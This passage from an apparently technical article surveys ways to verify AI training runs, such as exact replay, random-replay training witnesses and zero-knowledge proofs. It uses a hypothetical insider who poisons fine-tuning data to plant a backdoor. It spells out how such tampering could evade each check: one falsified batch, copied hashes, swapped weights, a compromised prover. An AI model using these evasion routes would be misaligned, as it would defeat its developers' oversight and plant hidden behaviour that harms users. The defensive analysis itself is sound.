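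Their own test rests on a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Under their assumptions, honest checkpoints reveal more about the training data than checkpoints from a forger who steers towards the stolen model whatever the data is. The verifier uses this without seeing the data:

1. She creates a small set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them moves the model along the recorded path.
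2. She trains three new models on those images.
3. She tests the new models on real images. If several people claim the model, the one whose record leads to the highest accuracy wins.

The team tried this with three kinds of image classifier on two datasets, using seven forged records for each combination. With the largest set of artificial images, the honest record had the highest accuracy in all six combinations, between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With fewer images, a forgery sometimes had higher accuracy, and in one case with 100 images the honest record's accuracy was only 0.54 times that of the best forgery.

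The margins tended to grow with larger models and harder datasets, but Chang, Jiang and colleagues have not tried the scheme on language models. They expect the size of those models to be a problem, and most methods for making the artificial data were designed for images. The scheme would not help much against an insider anyway, because it chooses between rival records of the same model, and a company investigating its own staff usually has only one. The engineer's checkpoints also depend on the training data, as those in an honest record should under the theorem.

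### A few hundred extra examples

Suppose the engineer's two hundred conversations average about 4,900 tokens each, like the rest of Rufus-Air's fine-tuning data, for a total of roughly a million tokens. Each stretch of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million, so her addition would be 0.2 per cent of one stretch. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment was 25 times as large. Hers would be unlikely to cause a visible jump in the weights, and even if the verifier happened to replay the right stretch, the difference might well be within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues say that any check that uses much less compute than the original run is almost certain to miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples. That may be all an insider needs, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

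Shorter intervals between checkpoints would help. Her million tokens would fill about two steps of the GPT-2 run, and Jia and colleagues found very little noise when they replayed one step at a time. But the company would have to save 18,000 checkpoints instead of 18, and the verifier would have to pick the right steps to replay.

Exact replay avoids this problem because it needs no tolerance. The auditor still has to pick the right stretch, and choosing one of 18 at random would find it less than 6 per cent of the time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is one of the papers that have since combined occasional replay with checks that need less computation.

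The older methods could still be useful once an investigation has begun. If security staff find the two hundred conversations on the engineer's laptop, they have the text that the memorization test was missing and can calculate that text's jump at every saved checkpoint. A clear peak at one checkpoint would suggest when the conversations entered the run, even if the run was not deterministic. Choi and colleagues did not test this use, and the effect fades late in training, which could make the result unclear.

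The seed could help if the engineer's conversations were already in the dataset when the company calculated it. She couldn't remove them from the record afterwards, because the order of the data would no longer match the checkpoints. But she could still secretly add examples after the company had calculated the seed.

None of this carries over easily to reinforcement learning. The model generates its rollouts during the run, so the company can't calculate a seed from them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply there.

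## Open-1B: a pretraining run that outsiders can re-run step by step

Exact replay would catch the small additions that Choi and colleagues' tests miss, provided the auditor can reproduce the trainer's arithmetic. In September 2026 Gensyn, a start-up that builds verification tools for AI, published a language model designed for exact replay from its first training step. The model, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn released the weights, the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. It also released a program that repeats any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should produce the same bits as the original cluster.

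### Making different chips agree

The run's arithmetic uses RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, which adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early version multiplied matrices. That version computed many entries of the result in parallel but added the products within each entry one after another. A sum of 2,048 products therefore always ran from the first product to the last, however many threads the chip had.

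Chips also disagree for reasons unrelated to order, and Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with each of them:

- Fused multiply-add. Chips can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once, or with two that round twice. Take 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2, with two significant digits. The fused version gives 1.21 − 1.2 = 0.01. The separate version first rounds 1.21 to 1.2 and ends up with 0. Compilers pick one or the other as it suits them, so RepOps always uses the separate version.
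- Subnormals. These are numbers so close to zero that a chip stores them with less precision. Apple's GPUs treat them as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero everywhere.
- Division. Averaging over six machines means dividing by six. An ordinary processor does the division, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, which can change the last bit. The cluster and the auditor both multiply by the same stored constant.
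- Random numbers. One seed gives three different sequences on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and a processor. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the 500th number is the same on any chip.

### One order for the data and the sums

In ordinary training software, the order of the data depends on the number of GPUs. If a cluster loses a machine and restarts with fewer GPUs, the batches change, and an auditor with one GPU would get different batches again.

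Open-1B instead uses a single numbered stream of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long. One random generator picks the source of the next document (general web pages, educational pages, code, or science and mathematics). Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. All the generators start from the seed 42 and other public constants. The GPUs then take windows in turn. With 48 GPUs, window 75 goes to GPU 27. It would go to GPU 11 if there were 32 GPUs, but it would still contain the same text and belong to the same step. A small record of the position in the stream lets an auditor start in the middle.

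After working through their windows, the GPUs add up their gradients. Open-1B ran on six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the software adds the eight contributions in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7. It then combines the machines' totals in pairs, as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). NVIDIA's communication software is faster, but an auditor with one GPU could not reproduce its order of addition.

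At every step the software also hashes the data, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer state. The run would be just as reproducible without these hashes, but an auditor could compare her results only at checkpoints.

### Replaying one step

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 40,001. At this stage of the run, a step uses 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Her computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another:

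1. It loads the checkpoint from the end of step 40,000, which takes up about 16 GB with the optimizer state, and checks its hash.
2. It rebuilds the batch from the public dataset and the recorded position in the stream.
3. It takes the 24 sequences that belonged to the first GPU, in six groups of four, and adds up their gradients.
4. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first machine, adding each result to a running total.
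5. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six totals in the cluster's order. Totals that have to wait go to disk, so the computer never holds more than two in memory.
6. It applies the optimizer, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one for step 40,001.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but their speed tests allow an estimate. Eight H100 GPUs with the same software processed 42,100 tokens a second, so a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for the step. Steps in the last tenth of the run would take twice as long because the batches are twice as big. The step involves roughly 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, so a laptop that managed a trillion a second would need about 15 hours.

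Step 40,001 is also convenient because it comes right after a saved checkpoint. Gensyn released full checkpoints only every 100 steps, because keeping all 80,957 would take about 1.3 petabytes. To check step 40,050, the auditor has to start from step 40,000 and replay 50 steps, which would take an H100 about half a day. She may as well check the whole 100-step interval, which would take about 25 hours.

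### Sharing the audit

One H100 would need about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, so Gensyn plans to have many independent auditors certify a few steps each. If each of the roughly 810 intervals between checkpoints replays correctly and ends at exactly the checkpoint where the next one begins, the certificates link the random starting weights to the finished model.

Replaying only some of the intervals gives much weaker evidence. If the engineer slips her two hundred conversations into the batch at step 40,050, the replay fails in that interval, but every later interval starts from her altered weights and replays without a problem.

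The paper reports no audits by outsiders. Gensyn's evidence comes from restarts. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint and repeating some steps, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This is a fair test of whether the same cluster can reproduce its results. An outsider repeating steps on a different chip would test the stronger claim that the run can be reproduced on other hardware.

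Donaghy and colleagues also leave open what to do about auditors who don't re-run anything. The correct hash is already public, so a lazy volunteer could copy it and report a match. Gensyn could ask each auditor for an unpublished number from the middle of the step, which only someone who had done the calculation would know.

### How Verde settles a dispute

An auditor might report a mismatch that Gensyn denies. Gensyn's earlier protocol, Verde, can settle such a dispute without a third party repeating much of the work. Arun and colleagues designed it for customers who rent computing power from strangers and give the same training job to two providers. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

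The referee begins by looking for the first training step on which the providers disagree. The search resembles the repeated halving used by Srivastava and colleagues, except that each provider sends more hashes per round. With 20 checkpoints, the providers re-run only the twentieth of the job where the disagreement began and save 20 new checkpoints within it. They repeat this until they reach a single step. Together, the re-runs take less than 6 per cent of the original computation.

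The search then continues inside that step. A step is a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the providers hash the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee looks at the first operation where their records differ:

- If they ran different operations, he checks which one matches the model's specification.
- If they used different inputs, he asks for proof of where the input came from. A Merkle proof shows whether it belongs to the agreed starting checkpoint, for example.
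- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, he runs that one operation himself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The engineer's conversations would appear as a disagreement over inputs. The referee could see without doing any arithmetic that the conversations are not in the declared data.

Verde accepts the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. But if both providers train on the same altered folder, their hashes match and nobody calls the referee. A lab that used Verde to guard against tampering by its own staff would have to give the second team a separate copy of the data, made before the engineer had access to the data. The lazy volunteer who copies the published hash is a problem here too, because the copied hash always matches.

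### What reproducibility cost

Gensyn used 48 H100s for 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. The GPUs achieved only about 5 per cent of their theoretical peak on the model's arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues also ran the same model, recipe and data stream in standard PyTorch with 16-bit numbers (the bf16 format) to compare speeds:

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | Times slower than PyTorch |
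|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 | 12.2 to 8.8 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 | 6.8 to 5.2 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 7.2 to 6.7 |

At the speed in the first row, 48 GPUs would process the 400 billion tokens in about four days. The measured gap between RepOps and PyTorch is slightly smaller on the larger cluster, mostly because Gensyn's machines had a slow network, which slowed PyTorch more. A lab with a fast network should see a gap closer to the one on eight GPUs.

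The last row describes the actual run. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, and steps typically lasted 28 seconds for most of the run. Hashing was slow because the software first copied everything from the GPUs to the CPUs. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the GPUs.

Gensyn trained in 8-bit integers (int8) to recover some speed. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the GPU's fast tensor cores can add them in any order and get the same sum. That probably explains much of the difference between the two RepOps rows without hashing.

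Reproducibility made the model worse. By the end of the run, its training loss was about 0.2 higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on unseen text fell by 0.2 between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. On standard benchmarks, Open-1B averaged 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Some of that difference arises because Open-1B was trained on a tenth as many tokens, which Gensyn attributes partly to the overhead of reproducibility.

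In 2025 Arun and colleagues had measured a much smaller slowdown. Training a Llama model with a billion weights on one A100 GPU took 67 per cent longer with RepOps than with PyTorch. The Open-1B figures are the better guide, because both of the earlier runs used 32-bit numbers, so PyTorch couldn't use the much faster 16-bit arithmetic of a normal training run.

A lab worried about its own staff could avoid most of this overhead by giving its auditors the same kind of GPU as the training team and using deterministic kernels like DeepSeek's. Gensyn accepts the overhead so that people without H100s can check the run. The data stream and the hash at every step would be useful to a lab even without RepOps.

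### What a complete audit would show about an insider

If auditors replayed every interval successfully, they would have very strong evidence for claim 2, that the declared code and data produced the base checkpoint. In that case, the engineer could not have added even one undeclared document.

An auditor can know which documents Open-1B was trained on without knowing what biases they contain, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be absolutely certain which biases may be present. Most of the 332 million documents come from public collections of web pages. Gensyn relied on those collections' own filters and added only three simple ones, such as dropping empty documents. If somebody had planted poisoned pages in one of the collections, every replay would still match the original run.

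Open-1B also stops at the base checkpoint, so the audit does not cover post-training, where Banerjee thinks attacks on data are more likely to succeed.

A developer also has to rule out manual interventions in advance. If engineers could skip steps by hand, an insider could choose which batches the model never learned from and blame instability each time. Gensyn's training code instead skips five steps when the gradient norm exceeds 5, a sign of instability. This happened at steps 1,782 and 43,737, and an auditor can recompute the gradient to confirm that the rule applied. The norm also reached 7.06 at step 247, during warmup, but the code skipped nothing, presumably because the rule was not active yet. An auditor who followed the paper's wording would skip steps there and get a mismatch, so the declaration has to include the exact code.

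Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps itself as proprietary. According to Gensyn's documentation, the proprietary parts of a related product, REE, come from Gensyn's servers under the company's own licence. This raises the same problem as Ken Thompson's doctored compiler. If an insider at Gensyn hid a change in RepOps, every auditor who downloaded the library would reproduce the tampered result and report a match.

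A replay would miss an honest mistake in the same way. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, Gensyn's attention kernel returned zeros for part of the gradient, and the effects became visible only after about 116 billion tokens. A replay with the same kernel would have returned the same zeros. To catch such problems, somebody outside Gensyn would have to write a second version of the library from a published specification. That version could be very slow, since it would only have to check a few steps.

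Software updates can break a replay, as they can with NVIDIA's library. REE, which makes the answers of finished models reproducible, changed the bit-level output of one kernel in version 0.6.0, so some records from version 0.5.0 may fail when a user checks them with the current version.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in this work. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville suggest using REE for customers who pay someone else to run a model, and for settling markets. In April 2026 Gensyn launched Delphi, where users trade on the outcome of events and AI models decide who was right. A few months earlier, it announced a public sale of its crypto token. The replay is just as convincing to someone who runs it, but Gensyn's commercial interest is a reason to want outsiders to run it before relying on the result.

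### Open runs without a bitwise guarantee

Other developers had already published their data and code. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and Marin, an open lab at the non-profit Open Athena, documents its experiments publicly as they run. Neither guarantees that training on different hardware will produce bit-for-bit identical results.

Such a guarantee would help, for example, with the institute's later work on OLMo 2 1B. According to allenai's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*, the institute produced a set of early checkpoints after finishing the original training, saving one every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how a model learns. If they had a hash for every step of the original run, they could also check whether the original model went through exactly those states.

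In August 2026, Marin began training a much larger model, with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gives a target of 18 trillion tokens, which would take more than 500 times as much computation as Open-1B. The architecture, the data and a live record of the run are public.

This openness would make some kinds of tampering harder. For example, outsiders could notice a dataset that an insider added through the normal tools. An insider would have a better chance of avoiding detection by leaving the public code alone and changing the files that a machine reads. The public logs would then look normal, because they contain only what the training program writes to them.

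Marin also predicts each large run's final loss in advance. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) mentions a public forecast for the current run, whose pretraining was due to end on 1 December. An earlier run with 129 billion weights came within 1 per cent of its forecast. Sabotage that ruined a model's training would probably make the final loss clearly miss the forecast, but a few hundred poisoned documents among 18 trillion tokens would barely change the average loss.

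Unlike Gensyn, Marin has also opened up post-training. Its Snowball model, with 67 billion weights, came out in October 2026, and Feuer (2026) says in *Post-Training in the Open* that all the information needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord. But Marin doesn't guarantee bitwise-identical results, so a mismatch on different hardware would not be evidence of tampering.

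## Certificates of training: random replay and zero-knowledge proofs

To be sure that nobody added data to Open-1B, an auditor has to replay every interval between checkpoints, which requires the data and weights. Two newer approaches would reduce these requirements. In random replay, a program repeats only a small share of the steps, chosen so that the trainer can't predict them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check a calculation without seeing the data or weights used in it.

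### How a training witness works

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma released Training Witnesses, a system that replays random steps of a training run while it is in progress and produces a signed certificate. They built it for machine-learning research, where readers can't tell whether a team trained its model on the test questions. They assume that the trainer may be dishonest and controls the training script, data, memory and storage, which is more than an insider at a lab usually controls.

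A program called the prover runs beside the training job on the same machines. It first records hashes of the starting weights, the starting optimizer state and the compiled code for a training step. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The prover records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. The training job carries out the step, and the prover records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
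3. The prover calculates a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key and the records so far. If the number is no higher than a threshold p, which was 0.01 in the tests, it will replay the step.
4. For a replay, the prover restores the old weights and optimizer state, runs the declared code on the recorded batch and compares the result with the record.
5. The prover signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and retires the signing key. A thief who steals a later key can't use it to rewrite earlier records.

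The trainer has to commit to a result before she can know whether the prover will check it, so she can't limit her cheating to unchecked steps.

The recipient checks the certificate without doing any training. She verifies the signatures, confirms that each step starts from the state the previous one produced, and compares the finished model with its record.

An ordinary hash of the whole model at every step would be too slow, so the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the smaller result, called a sketch. For example, multiplying a row of weights (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) by a single fixed column (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. Raising the first weight to 0.6 changes the product to 1.1, but someone could hide this by lowering the second weight to 0.3, which restores the product to 0.9. A hidden change therefore has to alter at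 least two weights in the same row when there is one column, and at least l + 1 when there are l columns.

The prover hashes each batch twice, first with an ordinary secure hash. The second method hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, which makes it possible to check later whether a particular passage was in the training data. If security staff found the engineer's two hundred conversations on her laptop, they could search the certificate for those conversations.

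### What the tests found

Suppose the engineer drops her conversations into the training folder. The job reads them, and the prover records them with the rest of the batch. A replay would pass, because the recorded batch did produce the new weights. But the company can compare the recorded batch from every step with its list of approved data, which would catch her without a replay.

To evade a certificate of training, an insider has to give the training job one batch and show the prover another, or alter the weights directly. The certificate then lists only approved data, and somebody has to replay a false step to expose her.

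Liu and Sharma simulated tampering by secretly replacing, adding or removing training sequences. By replaying 1 per cent of steps, they almost always detected tampering in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not reliably detect additions. Another 2026 scheme, by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, also replays random steps but saves the full training state for them, which made it much slower.

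The timing tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two H100 GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. RepOps, which had to give the same bits on any chip, made Open-1B's training about seven times slower. The overhead here was low partly because the prover replays a step on the machine that ran it, and partly because it copies data while GPUs that share a model are waiting for each other. Liu and Sharma have not tried the system on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

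### The odds for a few false steps

If the prover replays each step with probability p, a false step escapes with probability 1 − p. The choices are independent, so k false steps all escape with probability

(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

At p = 1 per cent, a single false step goes undetected 99 per cent of the time. The chance that every false step goes undetected falls to 37 per cent with 100 false steps and to 1 per cent with 459.

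Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run. If the engineer did the same, with one conversation in each of 200 steps, she would have a 13 per cent chance of escaping detection, but putting them all into one step would raise that to 99 per cent. Her conversations come to about a million tokens, so they would fit in a typical Open-1B batch, which held 4.7 million.

A false step could change the model much more than training on a single batch, because the recorded weights don't have to come from that step. The insider could train a private copy of the model for as long as she liked, then record its weights as the result of step 700. Step 701 would start from those weights, so the chain would be unbroken and the sketches would match. Only a replay of step 700 would expose the swap. The near-certain detection in the tests is therefore little evidence that this attack would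 be caught.

Short runs make matters worse. In a post-training stage of 100 steps, there is a 37 per cent chance that the prover replays nothing. A company can raise p, but catching a handful of false steps takes a very high rate:

| False steps | Share of steps to replay for a 1% chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 459 | 1% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 99% |

Replaying a step takes about as much computation as the original step, so replaying 37 per cent of steps adds more than a third to the computation, and replaying all of them doubles it. That would be very expensive for pretraining, but a lab could probably afford it for a short fine-tuning stage.

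The prover also needs a copy of the training state from before the step. It can save time by copying the state only every N steps, but then it has to work forward from the last copy to reach the step it wants. If a copy costs γ and a replayed step costs ε, the average extra cost per step is

γ/N + εp(N − 1)/2

which is lowest when N is about √(2γ/(εp)). Suppose a copy takes a fifth as long as a step. At p = 1 per cent, the prover should copy the state every six steps or so, for an extra cost of about 6 per cent. At 37 per cent it should copy nearly every step, for about 20 per cent. The replays themselves come on top.

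A cheater could also restart the run until no replay exposes her. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma allow one attempt per registered run and reject any run that stops early. They add that, at a 1 per cent replay rate, she would need about a hundred full training runs on average. That figure is for 459 false steps, and a cheater with only one would usually succeed on the first attempt. The rule is also hard to apply to large runs, which crash every few hours. A lab would have to let crashed runs resume, and investigate any crash that came just after the prover picked a step for replay.

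The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a false step, but Liu and Sharma don't prove this. A replay compares the whole optimizer state, but only the sketch of the weights and one randomly chosen weight. If a change leaves the sketch and the optimizer state intact, the replay exposes it only if it altered that one weight. Liu and Sharma looked for such changes by training a small model to misbehave on chosen text while trying to keep its sketch the same. The sketch still exposed every altered model they report, because rounding left small differences.

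### Who controls the program that checks

The certificate depends on a trusted core inside the prover. The core is a program that holds the secret keys, and it is obfuscated, meaning its code is scrambled so that people who have the file can't work out how it operates or extract the keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the core, copy its code or alter it without invalidating the certificate.

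If that assumption fails, a trainer with the keys could work out which steps the prover would replay and cheat on the rest, or sign a record of a replay that never took place. Someone reading the certificate would not notice, because they don't repeat any of the steps. In this respect the system is closer to attestation than to Open-1B's public replay, but it relies on scrambled code, whereas Atlas relies on a chip.

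Liu and Sharma's evidence for the assumption is thin. They gave their software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. Kimi K3 had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge this was not a professional security audit. An engineer might have months to try and would need to succeed only once. The prover also shares a Python session with the training script, so code in the script could try to alter the prover's functions. Liu and Sharma call their protection against this "best-effort".

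A lab could avoid much of the problem by keeping the keys away from the people it wants to check. Its security team could run a separate server that receives the fingerprints and picks the steps, then replay those steps on machines the engineer can't log in to.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted program on the trainer's machine. The trainer publishes commitments to her data and weights, then proves a statement such as "this training step, applied to the committed data, turns the first committed weights into the second". The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the data or weights.

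*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks. The trainer rewrites the step as equations between whole numbers, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. For functions that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials, she proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check these sums without adding them up.

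Suppose the trainer has committed to the function f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy and claims that its four values, when x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 11. The values are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. She adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 5x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, for which 3 + 5x gives 38. The trainer sends f(7, y) = 15 + 8y. The verifier checks that 15 + 23 = 38.
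3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which 15 + 8y gives 47. She asks the trainer to open the commitment at x = 7, y = 4, and checks that the value is 47.

If the trainer had claimed a total of 12, she would have had to send a false formula in the first round, such as 3 + 6x. At x = 7 this gives 45, while the true formula gives 38, so she would have to lie again in the second round. The verifier would then almost certainly catch her by checking against the commitment. She goes undetected only if a false formula agrees with the true one at the verifier's random number. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round here, and it is negligible with the large primes that real systems use. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

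The formulas in this example reveal some information about the four numbers, so real systems hide the formulas behind further commitments, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains.

### From small networks to fine-tuning

The first proofs of training covered only simple models such as logistic regression, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *zkDL* (2023) extended them to an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and took less than a second to prove an update on a batch of 64 examples. Kaizen, a 2024 system, combines the proofs for successive steps into one compact proof of the whole run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier.

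Researchers can now prove fine-tuning steps for much larger models if the training changes only a small adapter. Xia and colleagues timed one such system, VeriLoRA, on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving a single step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens. They found that proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself, although VeriLoRA's developers reported about 1,000 times. At 253 seconds a step, a run of 1,000 steps would take one GPU about 70 hours to prove.

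Proofs are slow partly because they must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one step of the 7-billion-weight model, and it can do this on one 80 GB GPU only by working through the layers one at a time.

These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they first convert the model to whole numbers, whereas training normally uses rounded floating-point numbers. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the original run produced the deployed weights bit for bit.

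The software can also have gaps. Xia and colleagues found that in a reworked version of zkLLM, which proves that an answer came from a given model, a proof still passed after someone had changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim being proved. An insider could exploit such a gap even though the mathematics is sound.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. This helps with claim 1 because an outsider can test a secret model and be sure the result came from the committed weights. It gives no evidence for claim 2, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless the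 auditor happened to include its trigger in the text.

### A design for frontier pretraining

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, sets out a design for much larger runs. The design's main purpose is to let governments enforce agreements on AI, for example by checking that a company stayed below a limit on computation. The company would keep its data, weights and model architecture secret.

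Before the run, the company publishes a combined hash that commits it to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, it commits to six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step by publishing their Merkle roots. The auditor also installs devices that hash the traffic between machines. Without these devices, the company could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

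The auditor picks steps to check only after these records are final. The company then repeats each chosen step on its own GPUs and proves that samples of the intermediate values are consistent with both the records and the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Unlike VeriLoRA, the design checks the rounded calculation that the GPUs performed.

The sampling follows the same formula as random replay. The auditor checks 4,605 random entries of each large matrix. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, she misses all of them with probability 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A proof therefore takes about 80,000 times less work than checking every entry.

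Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a dense model of 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3.1:

| What the company proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| One whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

One proposal is a mixture of about 10,600 checks over a run of 100,000 steps, with only ten of the checks covering a whole step. This would cost about $326,000, or a third of a per cent of a $100 million training budget. Proving every step in full would cost $1.4 billion.

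The design's estimated overhead is 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training, mostly for deterministic kernels. An earlier study put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. The figure for deterministic kernels was measured on a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, where training slowed by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent with texts of 8,192. The other figures are mostly estimates. Frontier runs often split each layer over several GPUs, and the existing deterministic ways to combine the results lose 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth between GPUs, so these runs would need a new kernel.

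Most of the system doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is the proof of the backward pass, which nobody has produced for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Their first goal is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimates. They also need a device that can hash network traffic at 400 gigabits a second and a reliable way to match that traffic to the values in the company's records.

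Faulty chips could make honest steps fail the audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size. If each error spoiled a different step and the auditor checked 1,000 of the 100,000 steps in full, one to ten honest steps would fail on average.

As with Training Witnesses, an auditor who checked a random sample of steps would probably miss a single falsified one. Checking 1,000 of the 100,000 steps would give the auditor a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If the insider got her conversations into the dataset before the company committed to it, every proof would pass. The design allows a company to prove that a public filter flags only a small share of a random sample of the data. But a sample of 10,000 from Rufus-Air's nine million fine-tuning examples would probably miss all two hundred of her conversations, and the filter would have to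 recognise any that the sample included.

Secrecy matters less when a lab is checking its own staff, because its auditors can usually see the data and weights. On these estimates, training costs about $1,000 a step, so proving a step in full costs about 14 times as much as rerunning it. The lab would do better to spend the money on replaying more steps. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to regulators or customers who aren't allowed to see the lab's data.

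So far, the design covers only the pretraining of dense models. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, would need an extension that proves which experts handled each token. For reinforcement learning, the company would also have to commit to the random seed behind each rollout and prove that the recorded model produced the recorded text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers.

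## Re-running post-training, including reinforcement learning

Open-1B's replay and the zero-knowledge design for frontier runs both stop at the base checkpoint, before the stages where an insider has the most access. These stages are much shorter than pretraining, so a lab can repeat more of them, but specifying exactly what to repeat is harder. Fine-tuning reads a dataset that exists before the run starts, while reinforcement learning produces most of its data during the run, using graders, tools and websites that may respond differently the next day.

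### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller dataset, so the same replay method applies. The auditor needs the starting checkpoint, the examples in order, the masks showing which tokens count, the code, the settings, the seed, and the same library versions and type of GPU. A lab of DeepSeek's size could replay every step of a stage like Rufus-Air's fine-tuning, and would find the engineer's two hundred conversations even if she had put them all in one batch.

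In preference training, a labeller usually compares two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Many methods also compare the model with a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, to keep it from drifting too far. The record also needs both answers, the label and the hash of the reference model. If the lab trains a separate reward model on the labels, that training run needs its own record. Labels are an attractive target because an engineer can flip two hundred of them, reversing what the model learns from those comparisons, without adding any text for a filter to detect.

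*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a company pays an outside provider to do its post-training on different GPUs. The company first publishes the starting checkpoint, the data, the training rules, the number of steps and the list of weights that may change. Auditors then replay randomly chosen intervals of the training and compare gradients, with a tolerance based on honest runs on several kinds of GPU. They compare gradients rather than weights because later operations, such as clipping, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. None of the tested attacks succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. The system added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

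This is better evidence than proof-of-learning could offer, but the design relies on a dishonest provider losing a deposit, and an employee pays none. The design also checks only a sample of the run, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state.

### What a reinforcement-learning log must contain

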